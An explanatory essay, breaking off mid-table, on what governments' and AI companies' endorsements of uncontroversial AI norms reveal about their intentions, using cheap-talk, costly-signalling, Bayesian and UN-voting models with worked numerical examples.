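# What agreeing to an uncontroversial AI norm reveals about intentions

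## What does it mean for an agreement to carry information?

Governments and AI companies often sign up to uncontroversial norms about AI, which are principles that nearly all relevant parties are willing to endorse in public, whatever they intend to do. Examples include the principles that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, that AI systems should be safe and trustworthy, and that developers should test powerful models before releasing them.

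Endorsements like these are hard to interpret. A party that means to keep the norm has every reason to sign. So does a party that means to drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient, because refusing would look bad and signing has almost no downside. What can an observer learn from a signature on a norm that nobody would argue against? Economists and scholars of international relations study the general question of what an outsider can infer from someone's words and actions when the relevant fact is private. Most of their vocabulary applies to AI pledges with little change.

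### Norms that nearly everyone endorses

Xi Jinping has agreed to such norms with two American presidents. In November 2024 he and Joe Biden affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In November 2026, after Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

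Larger groups do it too. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi lists 89 countries and international organisations as endorsers, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. All of them recognised that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation of public trust. In 2023, 15 leading AI developers made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included public reporting on what their models can do and research on risks to society, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

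These norms are uncontroversial partly because they specify so little. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that the same few words (transparency, accountability, fairness, safety) recur in one AI declaration after another. He writes that the most popular principles are also the most abstract, and that practical, specific commitments are rare.

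The New Delhi text is an extreme case. Its endorsers "recognize", "take note" and "acknowledge", and they describe nearly every framework they mention as "voluntary". It is hard to name an act that would violate the text, and without one, an endorser cannot be secretly planning a violation. By contrast, a government that let a machine make a launch decision would plainly have broken the nuclear norm, though outsiders might never find out.

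### Senders, receivers and types

Everyone who moves into a shared flat agrees that the kitchen should stay clean, so a newcomer's agreement doesn't help the existing tenants predict whether the newcomer will wash up late on a bad evening, when leaving the pan in the sink would be easier.

The newcomer is the *sender*, the party that signs or speaks, and the tenants are the *receiver*, the party that tries to infer the sender's intentions. The private fact that the receiver wants to know is the sender's *type*. Two types matter for promises. A *sincere* signatory intends to keep the norm even when breaking it would benefit it, and an *insincere* one does not. Insincere signatories include liars, but also parties that can keep a norm for years only because breaking it has never been worth the trouble.

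The receiver starts with a *prior belief*, a rough sense of how likely the sender is to be sincere. The sender then signs, refuses or stays silent, and the receiver either revises that belief or keeps it.

Refusing to sign an agreement doesn't necessarily show bad intent. The British government declined to sign the statement of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which committed signatories to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach, citing concerns about national security and "global governance" (Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). A government might refuse because it dislikes the norm, or because it takes the wording more seriously than the countries that signed. Silence is even harder to interpret, because the silent party may never have been invited to sign.

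Having only two types is a simplification, and so is assuming that a sender's type never changes. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States might reassure rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the standard models hold a state's type fixed, whereas in reality a country's decision-makers change, and so do their aims. Biden's affirmation in 2024 was therefore at best evidence about his own government.

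### Talk that costs nothing, and signals that cost something

*Cheap talk* is a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody, and cannot be checked by the receiver when it arrives. For example, a prospective flatmate might say "I'm very tidy".

Cheap talk can carry information, even though a false claim is as easy to make as a true one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job interview. Rayco, an employer, has a demanding job and an undemanding job to fill, and Sally, the applicant, knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in the job that doesn't suit her ability, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She then claims high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing. Endorsing an uncontroversial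 AI norm is usually like the second case, because governments and companies would all like to be seen as careful, whatever they plan to do.

A *costly signal* is an act that is worth its cost to a sincere party but not to an insincere one. The standard example is education. In the version in *Signalling* (Rasmusen 2005), half of all workers produce output worth 2 and the other half produce 5.5. Employers can see who has an education but not who is more able. Studying costs the less able worker 4 and the abler one about 1.45. If employers pay 5.5 to the educated and 2 to everyone else, education raises a worker's pay by 3.5, so only the abler workers gain by studying.

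- The less able worker would earn 5.5 − 4 = 1.5 by studying and 2 by not studying, and stays away.
- The abler worker would earn 5.5 − 1.45 = 4.05 by studying and 2 by not studying, and enrols.

The two types now act differently, so employers can tell them apart. This *separating* outcome depends on studying costing the two workers different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, Rasmusen notes, less able workers would imitate more able ones and education would stop working as a signal.

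*Pooling* is the outcome in which all types do the same thing, so that the act reveals nothing, as when every flatmate says "I'm tidy". Pooling can occur even when the act is costly. When Rasmusen raises the abler worker's output from 5.5 to 12 and changes nothing else, the separating outcome disappears. In one of the outcomes that replace it, both types study. Employers cannot distinguish them, so they pay every educated worker the average output, 7, and would pay an uneducated one only 2. Studying costs the less able worker 4, which leaves 3, still more than the uneducated wage. Employers learn nothing about who is abler, but both types study because employers would assume that an uneducated worker was the less able type.

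That second outcome is a fair model of many AI pledges. An insincere party signs because of what others would infer from a refusal, and it will spend some money and effort (a summit trip, a safety report, a few meetings) to avoid that inference. A pledge can therefore take real money and effort to make and still not distinguish sincere signers from insincere ones.

Writers on AI policy use the term "costly signal" more loosely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals in a 2023 brief as statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or monetary costs if it backed down. Its examples include votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models. By that definition a summit declaration may well qualify, since breaking it would cause some embarrassment. In the stricter sense it qualifies only if the embarrassment is enough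 to keep insincere parties from signing. The political scientist Quek (2020) uses the stricter sense in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, where a resolved party distinguishes itself by sending a signal whose cost makes an unresolved party unlikely to send it.

### How much an act should change a belief

Separating and pooling are the two ends of a scale, and most real cases sit somewhere between them. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence, covers the whole scale. Its simplest form uses odds. An observer who thinks a sender three times as likely to be sincere as insincere holds odds of 3 to 1. Then:

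posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the observer held before the signing, and the posterior odds are those the observer should hold after it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that a sincere party would sign, divided by the probability that an insincere party would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* says that a likelihood expresses how well a hypothesis predicts the data, so the ratio compares how well "sincere" and "insincere" each predicted the signature. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1.

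A ratio of 1 doesn't change an observer's belief. Suppose a hundred governments, some sincere and some not, consider a declaration, and nine in ten of each group sign it. The proportion of sincere governments is the same among the signers as it was in the original hundred, so learning that a government signed gives the observer no more reason to think it sincere.

The same arithmetic holds, counterintuitively, for rare acts. In another variant of Rasmusen's model, one worker in a thousand gets a free education regardless of ability, and nobody else studies. An employer who meets an educated worker should still put the chance of low ability at 0.5, because the free education was equally unlikely for workers of high and low ability. A surprising or historic signature is evidence of sincerity only if it would have been more surprising from an insincere party than from a sincere one.

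Repetition does not help either, because ten signatures that each have a likelihood ratio of 1 still have a combined ratio of 1. Floridi argues that declarations without enforcement even lose force as more of them are made, much as money loses purchasing power when a central bank prints too much.

Berger points out in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value*, an article on forensic evidence in court, that a likelihood ratio of 1 means "no evidence either way" only when one hypothesis is the negation of the other. Sincere and insincere meet that condition, because the insincere are defined as everyone who is not sincere. The condition fails if an observer separates out a third group, such as governments that have not made up their minds, and then compares only two of the three. Suppose the three groups are equally common, the sincere and the insincere always sign, and the undecided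 sign half the time. A signature does not help distinguish the sincere from the insincere, yet it raises the chance that the signer is sincere from a third to two fifths, because some of the undecided did not sign. The sincere therefore have to be compared with every party that does not mean to keep the norm, including the undecided.

Observers have to judge these probabilities for themselves, since a summit communiqué doesn't state them. Two reasonable observers may put the ratio for the same signature at 1.1 and at 2. With the rule, they can disagree specifically about whether an insincere party would have signed, refused, bargained or paid in the same way.

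### Revealing, binding and coordinating

An agreement can matter without revealing anything about intentions, and much confusion about AI pledges comes from treating its possible effects as one.

In Rasmusen's model, education shows employers how able a worker already is, without making the worker more productive. A deposit on a rented flat instead changes incentives. Careful and careless tenants both pay it, so the landlord doesn't learn which kind has moved in, but the careless tenant now has a reason to look after the flat. Patell and Guest make the same distinction for states. A government can try to convince others that it does not want to do some harmful thing, or it can arrange matters so that it would have no incentive or no ability to do it.

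They add that the two often go together, since a signal that conveys intentions also puts the sender's reputation at risk if the sender later reneges. The distinction still matters in practice. An observer who cares only about conduct can be content with an agreement that every type signs, provided the penalty for breaking it is large enough. But the same agreement reveals very little about what the other side will do once the penalty is gone or the other side is strong enough to ignore it.

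Farrell and Rabin describe two properties a single message can have. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, which lets the listener learn from it. It is *self-committing* if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

Their dinner example has both properties, and it shows that an agreement can be useful even when sincerity was never in doubt. Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Susan says she is going to the second one, and Roberto believes her and goes there too. He has learned her plan, but not whether she keeps promises when breaking them would benefit her, because breaking this one would only leave her eating alone. Her remark was still useful because without it they might have gone to different restaurants.

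Some uncontroversial AI norms may be like this. Bessent said that competition with China had nothing to do with the rule on human involvement in military operations. If he is right, and neither government would gain from letting a machine start a major operation on its own, both would probably have followed the rule without an agreement. The agreement would reveal little and constrain neither of them, but it could still help each side know what to expect from the other.

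For that to work, both sides need to have the same rule in mind, just as Susan and Roberto needed to mean the same restaurant. In the remarks AsiaOne carries, Bessent first described a rule about "any military decisions" and then one about "major military actions". An AI system that picks targets for a small drone strike with no human in the loop would break the first rule but might well comply with the second.

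## How much does a signature tell us when almost everyone signs?

Insincere parties will probably refuse to sign an uncontroversial norm slightly more often than sincere ones, perhaps because an audience at home dislikes the norm and they don't value it enough to sign anyway. A signature is then weak evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1, and a refusal is stronger evidence of insincerity, with a ratio well below 1.

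### Two hundred governments

Suppose 200 governments consider a declaration, and an observer knows that half of them are sincere but not which half. Of the sincere governments, 98 sign, as do 90 of the insincere ones, and the rest refuse. These rates are invented, but when nearly everyone endorses a norm, sincere and insincere governments will both sign at high rates.

188 governments sign, and 98 of them are sincere. A signature should therefore raise the observer's belief that a government is sincere from 50% to 98/188, or about 52%. Twelve governments refuse, and only two are sincere, so a refusal should lower that belief from 50% to 2/12, or about 17%.

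Information theorists measure how much an observation settles in *bits*. The answer to a yes-or-no question is worth one bit if both answers were equally likely, so the observer would gain one bit by learning a government's type outright. An observer who puts the probability of sincerity at p still lacks this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy H is 1 bit when p is 50%. It falls to about 0.999 after a signature and about 0.65 after a refusal, so a signature gives us about 0.001 bits of information and a refusal about 0.35. Since 94% of the governments sign, the expected gain is 0.94 × 0.001 + 0.06 × 0.35, or about 0.02 bits. More than nine-tenths of that comes from the 6% who refuse.

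The asymmetry follows from simple accounting. Signing and refusing sort the same 200 governments into two groups without changing any of them, so the observer's belief, averaged over all 200, has to stay at 50%. The 188 signers gain about 2.1 percentage points each, which makes 400 in total, and the 12 refusers lose 33.3 points each, which also makes 400. In general:

share who sign × credit for signing = share who refuse × blame for refusing

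When 94% sign, the credit for signing can be only 6/94 of the blame for refusing, or about a sixteenth.

How far beliefs move also depends on where they start. With the same signing rates:

| Belief beforehand | After a signature | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 50% | 52% | 17% |
| 90% | 91% | 64% |

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one observation more favourable than another if it leaves the receiver with a better opinion whatever the receiver believed beforehand. By that definition, a signature is more favourable than a refusal in every row. But a trusted government that refuses (64%) is still more credible than an unknown one that signs (52%).

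These figures for refusals are sensitive to small changes because the likelihood ratio divides one small number by another. Suppose that 8 of the 100 sincere governments refuse instead of 2, because a few more dislike the forum or the wording. Then 8 of the 18 refusals are sincere, and a refusal lowers the observer's belief that a government is sincere from 50% to only about 44%. The expected information falls from about 0.02 bits to less than 0.001. Only six of the 200 governments have behaved differently, and an observer could misjudge a number that small. If ten sincere governments refused, a refusal would not change the observer's belief at all, and if 20 did, it would raise that belief to 67%.

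### Honour and stigma

The accounting explains what observers should conclude from a signature or a refusal. The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, add what people do when they know that others will draw such conclusions. In their model each person has a private level of public spirit, v, and chooses whether to do something that benefits others at a cost to themselves. Everyone whose v is above some cutoff v\* takes part, and everyone below it stays out. Observers see only who took part, and form an average opinion of each group:

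honour = E[v | v ≥ v\*]

stigma = E[v | v < v\*]

E[v | …] is the average of v among the people who meet the condition. The social pressure to take part is the difference between the two, multiplied by a number μ for how much people care about their image:

Δ(v\*) = μ × (honour − stigma)

Suppose v runs evenly from 0 to 100, so that the average person has 50. If 94% take part, the cutoff is 6. Those who take part average 53 and those who stay out average 3, so taking part raises a person's image by 3 points and staying out lowers it by 47. If only 6% take part, taking part raises it by 47 points and staying out lowers it by 3. Bénabou and Tirole call the common kind of behaviour "respectable", meaning things that "everyone but the worst people do", such as not committing serious crimes. They call the rare kind "admirable", such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Signing an uncontroversial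 norm is respectable behaviour in this sense.

The cutoff depends on the pressure. A person takes part if public spirit, any material reward and the pressure Δ together outweigh the burden of taking part. When most people have middling values of v and few have extreme ones, Δ is lowest where taking part and staying out are both common, and it rises as either becomes rare. So once a norm is respectable, each additional signer makes it more embarrassing to be among the few who have not signed. Insincere parties feel that embarrassment as much as sincere ones do, which is a reason to expect a figure like the 90% in the example.

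The pressure to conform can also weaken. Bénabou and Tirole report work by Besley, Jensen and Persson on local taxes in Britain between 1980 and 2009. Compliance was 97% before the government replaced a property tax with an unpopular poll tax in 1990. Evasion then rose to about 15%. The poll tax ended in 1993, but evasion was still above its old level in 2009, and it lasted longer in places where the initial revolt had been larger. In the model, evasion becomes less shameful as more people evade, so some go on evading after their original reason has gone. If the same holds for declarations, a few refusals by well-regarded governments would make the next refusal less damaging to a government's reputation, and also less informative about its intentions.

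This result depends heavily on the assumption that people in the model differ only in v, so everyone who stays out cares less than everyone who takes part. But governments also differ in how hard it is for them to sign. A government with a strict legislature, or one in a quarrel with the host, may care a great deal about the norm and still stay away. Such governments are the extra sincere refusers who raised the figure from 17% to 44%.

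### When silence counts as bad news

A separate argument in economics supports an even harsher view of those who hold back. Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them, and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom shows that the buyer will assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

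A laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) illustrates the steps. A sender receives a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and can reveal it or stay silent, but can't lie. The sender earns more when the receiver guesses a higher number, and the receiver earns more for an accurate guess. Suppose for simplicity that all five numbers are equally likely.

- If everyone stayed silent, the receiver's best guess would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it.
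- That leaves 1, 2 and 3 among the silent, with an average of 2, so a sender with a 3 reveals it too.
- That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, and the sender with a 2 now speaks up as well.

Only the sender with a 1 has no reason to speak, so the receiver can conclude that silence means 1. Economists call this *unraveling*. Milgrom's proof uses the same reasoning as the example of the 200 governments. Every sender can disclose everything, so none will accept being thought worse than they are. But the receiver's opinions must be right on average, so no sender can be thought better than they are either.

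The argument concerns evidence like good test data, which a salesman with a bad product can't produce. An insincere government can produce a signature, so the argument applies more directly to facts that outsiders could check, such as a developer's results on a safety test. It supports a weaker conclusion about declarations. If every party that wants to look careful can sign without giving anything up, outsiders have reason to ask why some don't.

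Even for checkable facts, unraveling depends on several assumptions holding at once. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the theory, lists eight, including that quality has a single dimension, sellers know their own quality, disclosure is free and buyers draw rational conclusions from silence. Several of these look doubtful for AI declarations.

*Speaking may take effort.* In that case, only senders with numbers above some threshold speak. If the effort of revealing a number is equivalent to losing 0.8 points in the game, a sender with a 2 stays silent, because silence earns a guess of 1.5 and revealing the 2 is worth only 1.2. The receiver can then infer only that a silent sender has a 1 or a 2. A small government that can't spare officials for a summit is in a similar position.

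*Some senders may have nothing to reveal.* *Certification Design with Common Values* describes Dye's result that when some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers of poor goods can hide among them. Suppose a third of the senders in the game never receive a number and can't prove it. The receiver's best guess about a silent sender's number then rises to about 2.3, so senders with a 1 or a 2 prefer to stay silent. Similarly, governments that have formed a bad policy on AI can hide among those that have not yet formed one.

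*The receiver may already know a lot.* Harbaugh and To (2005) argue that unraveling breaks down once receivers have their own private information, and note that academics at universities with doctoral programmes use their titles less than academics elsewhere. A government with a long record of keeping its promises might likewise see little need to sign.

Audiences may want different things, and silence can be the safest choice for someone who doesn't know which answer they would like. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) points to defendants who stay silent in court and politicians who keep their tax returns private, even though silence makes their audiences suspicious. A government may face voters who want strict AI rules, an industry that wants none and an ally whose view keeps changing.

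Publishing results or signing a text once may create an expectation of doing so again. Dranove and Jin mention sellers with good results today who fear having to publish worse ones later. Similarly, a government could decline to sign a harmless text because it expects a demanding one next year and doesn't want to explain why it signed only the first.

Finally, receivers may fail to draw the conclusion. Jin and colleagues ran their game for 45 rounds with 324 people. About 95% of senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it, as the theory predicts, but most senders with a 2 hid it. They were right to hide it, because receivers underestimated how often people with a 2 or a 3 speak up, and so guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Players behaved as predicted only in the version where they switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round. Telling them late in a session how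 often each number had been disclosed was not enough to produce the predicted behaviour.

Observers of international declarations almost never get feedback like that, since they seldom find out whether someone who refused to sign would have kept the norm. They may well punish refusals less than the theory recommends. It is hard to call this a mistake, though, because there are many innocent reasons for silence in diplomacy, and the game excludes all of them.

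### What votes at the United Nations reveal

Political scientists have long had to deal with near-unanimity when they study what states prefer, because their largest body of evidence is votes in the UN General Assembly. Many of them use *item response models*, which researchers also apply to exam answers. A resolution that every state supports does not help a researcher rank the states, just as an exam question that every student gets right does not help an examiner rank the students.

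In the basic model, the probability that state i votes yes on resolution j is

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the state's position on some underlying scale, called its *ideal point*. The resolution's difficulty, αⱼ, is how far along the scale a state must be before it is likely to vote yes. Its discrimination, βⱼ, is how sharply the vote separates states with different positions. Researchers see only the votes, and estimate all three sets of numbers together by looking for values that make those votes likely.

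The 200 governments fit this formula. Let θ = 0 for insincere governments and θ = 1 for sincere ones, with β = 1.7 and α = −2.2. The model then gives insincere governments a 90% chance of signing and sincere ones a 98% chance. If β stays the same and α rises to 0.85, which makes the text harder to support, the chances fall to 30% and 70%. A signature then raises the probability that a government is sincere from 50% to 70%, and a refusal lowers it to 30%. The expected information is about 0.12 bits, more than five times as much as before. The text separates the two types just as sharply, in the sense that β is unchanged, but now a substantial number of governments refuse.

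A vote gives information about θ in proportion to β²p(1 − p), where β is the vote's discrimination and p is the probability of a yes. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a state that could go either way, 0.056 for one that is 94% likely to vote yes, and 0.01 at 99%. The model can't estimate β for a unanimous vote, because a very low difficulty explains the result equally well at any value of β. Researchers therefore often drop such votes. The University College London lecture *Unsupervised Scale Measurement II*, for example, fits the model to 60 countries and 348 early General Assembly votes after excluding the unanimous ones.

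The best-known estimates come from Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*. They place every state on one scale from 1946 to 2012, and interpret a state's position on it as its attitude to the liberal order led by the United States. Their ordinal model treats yes, abstain and no as three ordered steps. The UN's agenda changes from year to year, so a state could seem to move only because the Assembly voted on different subjects. To prevent this, they use resolutions with nearly the same content in several sessions as fixed points that link one year's scale to the next.

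Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that this approach leaves out most of the Assembly's decisions. Depending on the year, between 50% and 90% of resolutions pass without a recorded vote. One of these, on Afghanistan, was on the US State Department's list of important decisions for 1988. Häge and Hug count each such resolution as a yes from every member, and then use a measure called κ, which discounts the agreement that two states would reach by chance, given how often each votes yes.

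Whether consensus decisions are counted affects results. An influential study examined whether the United States gives more aid to countries that vote with it. A replication tried two measures of voting similarity, each with and without consensus decisions. Only κ with consensus decisions included showed a statistically significant link to aid.

Their objection is fair when the question is how similar states' positions are. A hundred unanimous resolutions do show that states agree on a hundred things, at least in public, and a researcher who discards them will exaggerate the conflict between states. But unanimous votes don't help rank states, and they help even less in judging sincerity. Häge and Hug list reasons why a yes vote might misrepresent a state's position, such as pressure from peers, threats or promises from a stronger state, and vote trading. An ideal point also measures what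 a state supports, not whether it would keep a promise when it could gain by breaking it. The same caution applies when researchers such as Yonatan Lupu use treaty membership instead of votes.

### Interpreting a refusal

Someone who refuses to sign may be objecting from either direction. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) describe a liberal member of the US Congress who votes against bills because they are not liberal enough, while Republicans vote against the same bills because they are not conservative enough. The basic item response model can't represent this, because its probability of a yes only rises, or only falls, as θ increases. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use a model in which opposite motives can produce the same vote. It gives nearly the same estimates as the standard model when legislators don't behave this way.

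Governments could refuse to sign a vague text about human control of weapons for opposite reasons. One wants a binding ban and thinks the text will delay it, while another wants no limits at all. An observer should look at whether each government proposed a stronger or weaker text around the time it refused, and whether it accepts the same norm in another forum or in its own law. An objection to the wording is more believable from a government that has offered alternative wording, and an objection to the forum is more believable from one that has signed something similar elsewhere. The observer should also check whether the government had time to consult its ministries before the signing.

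A refusal is hardest to interpret when nobody was expected to refuse. If both types always sign, the probability of a refusal is zero for both, and applying Bayes' rule to a refusal means dividing zero by zero. Milgrom meets the same problem in his sales model. In one possible outcome, the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports, and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Milgrom finds this unnatural because a real buyer would pay attention to precise information that arrived unexpectedly. He therefore requires what David Kreps and Robert Wilson called a *sequential equilibrium*. The buyer must form a view of what each possible report means, including reports the salesman never makes, and act sensibly on that view.

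This requirement still allows a wide range of beliefs about someone who refuses to sign a declaration. An observer may be certain that anyone who unexpectedly refuses is insincere. If everyone expects this, everyone signs, and the observer never sees a refusal that could correct the belief. The employers in Rasmusen's second outcome likewise assumed the worst about uneducated workers and never met one.

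An observer can make this guess more carefully by imagining that each type refuses on rare occasions, through accident or unusual circumstances, and asking which type would do so more often. Only the ratio of the two refusal rates matters. If 1 in 10,000 sincere parties and 5 in 10,000 insincere ones would refuse, a refusal lowers the probability that a party is sincere from 50% to 17%, just as it did with rates of 2% and 10%. So an observer who has never seen a refusal can still reason about one if they can explain why one type would refuse more often.

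How to interpret a refusal depends on what signing would oblige a government to do. If a text binds nobody and nobody will check compliance, an insincere government has little to gain by refusing, because it can sign, get the small credit and ignore the text later. A sincere government that doubts it could comply, or thinks the wording is wrong, has more reason to stay out, because it would take its own signature seriously. An unexpected refusal of such a text may even be mild evidence of sincerity. If the text brings inspections or penalties, an insincere government can avoid them by staying out, and it becomes reasonable to interpret a refusal as a sign of insincerity.

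## When can a promise that costs nothing be believed?

The example of the 200 governments assumed that sincere and insincere parties sign at almost the same rate. Whether they do depends on what each type wants its listeners to believe. Sally's job interviews are the two extremes. In one she has no reason to lie, and in the other she claims high ability whether or not she has it.

Governments often fall somewhere in between. One that keeps humans involved at every step of its air defence may want to exaggerate its caution to rivals, but not so much that they expect it to react slowly to an attack.

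### Messages that name only a range

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out what such a speaker can credibly say. In the simplest version of its model, the sender knows a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender says something, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's *bias*, which both know. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal.

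Let θ be how much restraint a government really intends to show in its military use of AI, and let the action be how far a rival relaxes in response. The rival wants to relax exactly as much as the facts justify, but the government wants it to relax by 0.1 more.

Precise claims then break down. A government at 0.4 claims 0.5, the rival learns to subtract 0.1, and the government starts claiming 0.6. But suppose that only two phrases are in use, "low restraint" and "high restraint", and that the rival answers each with the average θ of the governments that use it. The only lie available is now a large one, and it may overshoot what the government wants. We can find where the two phrases must divide:

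1. Governments below some point t say "low" and those above it say "high". The rival answers "low" with t/2 and "high" with (1 + t)/2.
2. A government exactly at t must be indifferent between the phrases, or its neighbours on one side would switch.
3. It wants an action of t + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two answers, at t/2 + 0.25.
4. Solving t + 0.1 = t/2 + 0.25 gives t = 0.3.

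The rival responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. A government at 0.2 would like a response of 0.3. The truthful answer, "low", gets a response 0.15 away from that, and "high" gets one 0.35 away, so the government tells the truth.

The same calculation at every boundary makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. The whole scale has length 1 and the shortest range needs some length of its own, so N distinct messages are possible only if

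2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Bias b | Most distinct messages |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which tells the receiver nothing |

Crawford and Sobel showed that this is true beyond the example. Under standard assumptions, in every *equilibrium* of the game (a pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing only its own), the sender names only the range in which θ lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof and corrected them, and the theorem still holds.

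With a bias of 0.1, two crude phrases cut the rival's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. The sender gains as well. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course that with these payoffs both sides prefer whichever equilibrium conveys more information.

### What this suggests about vague wording

In the model, a speaker with a known reason to exaggerate may be believable only when speaking vaguely, which partly justifies the vagueness diplomats are often criticised for. In the example, "low restraint" covers 0 to 0.3 and "high restraint" covers 0.3 to 1, so a claim of low restraint is more precise than a claim of high restraint. A listener who hears that a government is "committed to responsible use" should assume a restraint level of about 0.65, the middle of the high range, rather than 1.

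But a vague phrase is informative only if less restrained governments would have chosen a different one. When 89 countries and organisations endorse the same text, it covers the whole scale of restraint, so endorsing it doesn't show where any of them falls. It is therefore more useful to ask whether anyone chose weaker words than how vague the shared words are. Kawamura, writing about decisions on public goods, finds that simple yes-or-no messages work well when exaggeration is the main distortion. This suggests that a choice between signing and not signing can be informative, provided that some parties would refuse.

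An audience can make a costless promise harder to believe. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) extends the model to talk in front of witnesses and combines the speaker's relations with them into a single "effective" bias. A larger effective bias allows fewer distinct messages. A leader at a summit speaks to voters, allies and investors as well as rivals, and probably has more reason to exaggerate there than in a private call.

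A government that wants as much trust as it can get, whatever its plans, can't credibly say "we are careful", but it may be able to say what it is *more* careful about. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who earns the same from selling either. The buyer will believe a statement about which good is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a government might credibly tell a rival that it guards its nuclear systems more strictly than its drones. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because the seller is exactly indifferent between the messages, so even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could decide what the seller says.

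Real speakers also tend to reveal more than theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that human subjects often do this and tests whether language models do too. Eight models played the sender and were told the number, the bias and the payoff rule. With a bias of 0.12, theory allows two distinct messages, but the seven models that kept reliably to the required format conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as those two messages would. They typically reported the true number plus the bias, which a receiver can undo by subtraction. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. However, a receiver can subtract only a bias it knows, and a government is not told how much its rival is exaggerating.

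### Why listeners can always ignore the words

If the rival ignores everything the government says, the government loses nothing by using the same words whatever its plans are, or by choosing words at random. And if its words have no connection with its plans, the rival is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Every cheap-talk game has one, whatever the payoffs, even when both sides would gain from honest talk.

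Cynics tend to treat summit declarations as empty. If readers expect the text to be empty, drafters gain nothing by making it meaningful, so it stays empty and the expectation proves correct.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but think it absurd to expect babbling when the speaker has no reason to lie. They remark that people who would treat Susan's "I'm off to Eatery 2" as noise "tend to eat alone". In their view, people who share a language start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. When talk fails, it is usually because listeners understand it but don't believe it.

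A condition that Wolitzky credits to Chen, Kartik and Sobel also rules out babbling in some cases. It requires that the worst possible sender not gain by confessing, that is, by proving its type. Suppose the bias is 0.1. Under babbling, a government at θ = 0 gets the average response, 0.5, although it wants 0.1. If it could prove that it was at 0, the rival would choose 0, which is closer to what it wants, so the condition rules out babbling. In the equilibrium with two phrases, the same government gets 0.15, which is closer still, so it would not gain by confessing. Once the bias passes 0.25, the worst government prefers to be treated as average, and babbling survives. This is probably the case for most uncontroversial norms, since few governments would rather have a rival think them reckless than ordinary.

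### Two tests for a promise

In Crawford and Sobel's model, θ is a fact that talk can't change. But a promise is about what the speaker will do later, and being believed may change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore need both of their tests. A promise is self-committing if it is worth keeping once it is believed, and self-signaling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true.

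Susan's dinner plan passes both tests, but a promise in a *prisoner's dilemma* fails both. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners each choose high or low effort. Each earns 7 if both choose high and 6 if both choose low. If they differ, the one who chooses low effort earns 8 and the other earns 5. Low effort earns more whatever the other partner does, so a partner who promises high effort has no reason to deliver it, but still wants the other to believe the promise.

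The hard case passes only one of the tests. Robert Aumann described it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Farrell and Rabin tell it as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, who must each choose between stag, which takes two, and rabbits, which one can catch alone. In each cell Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
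| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

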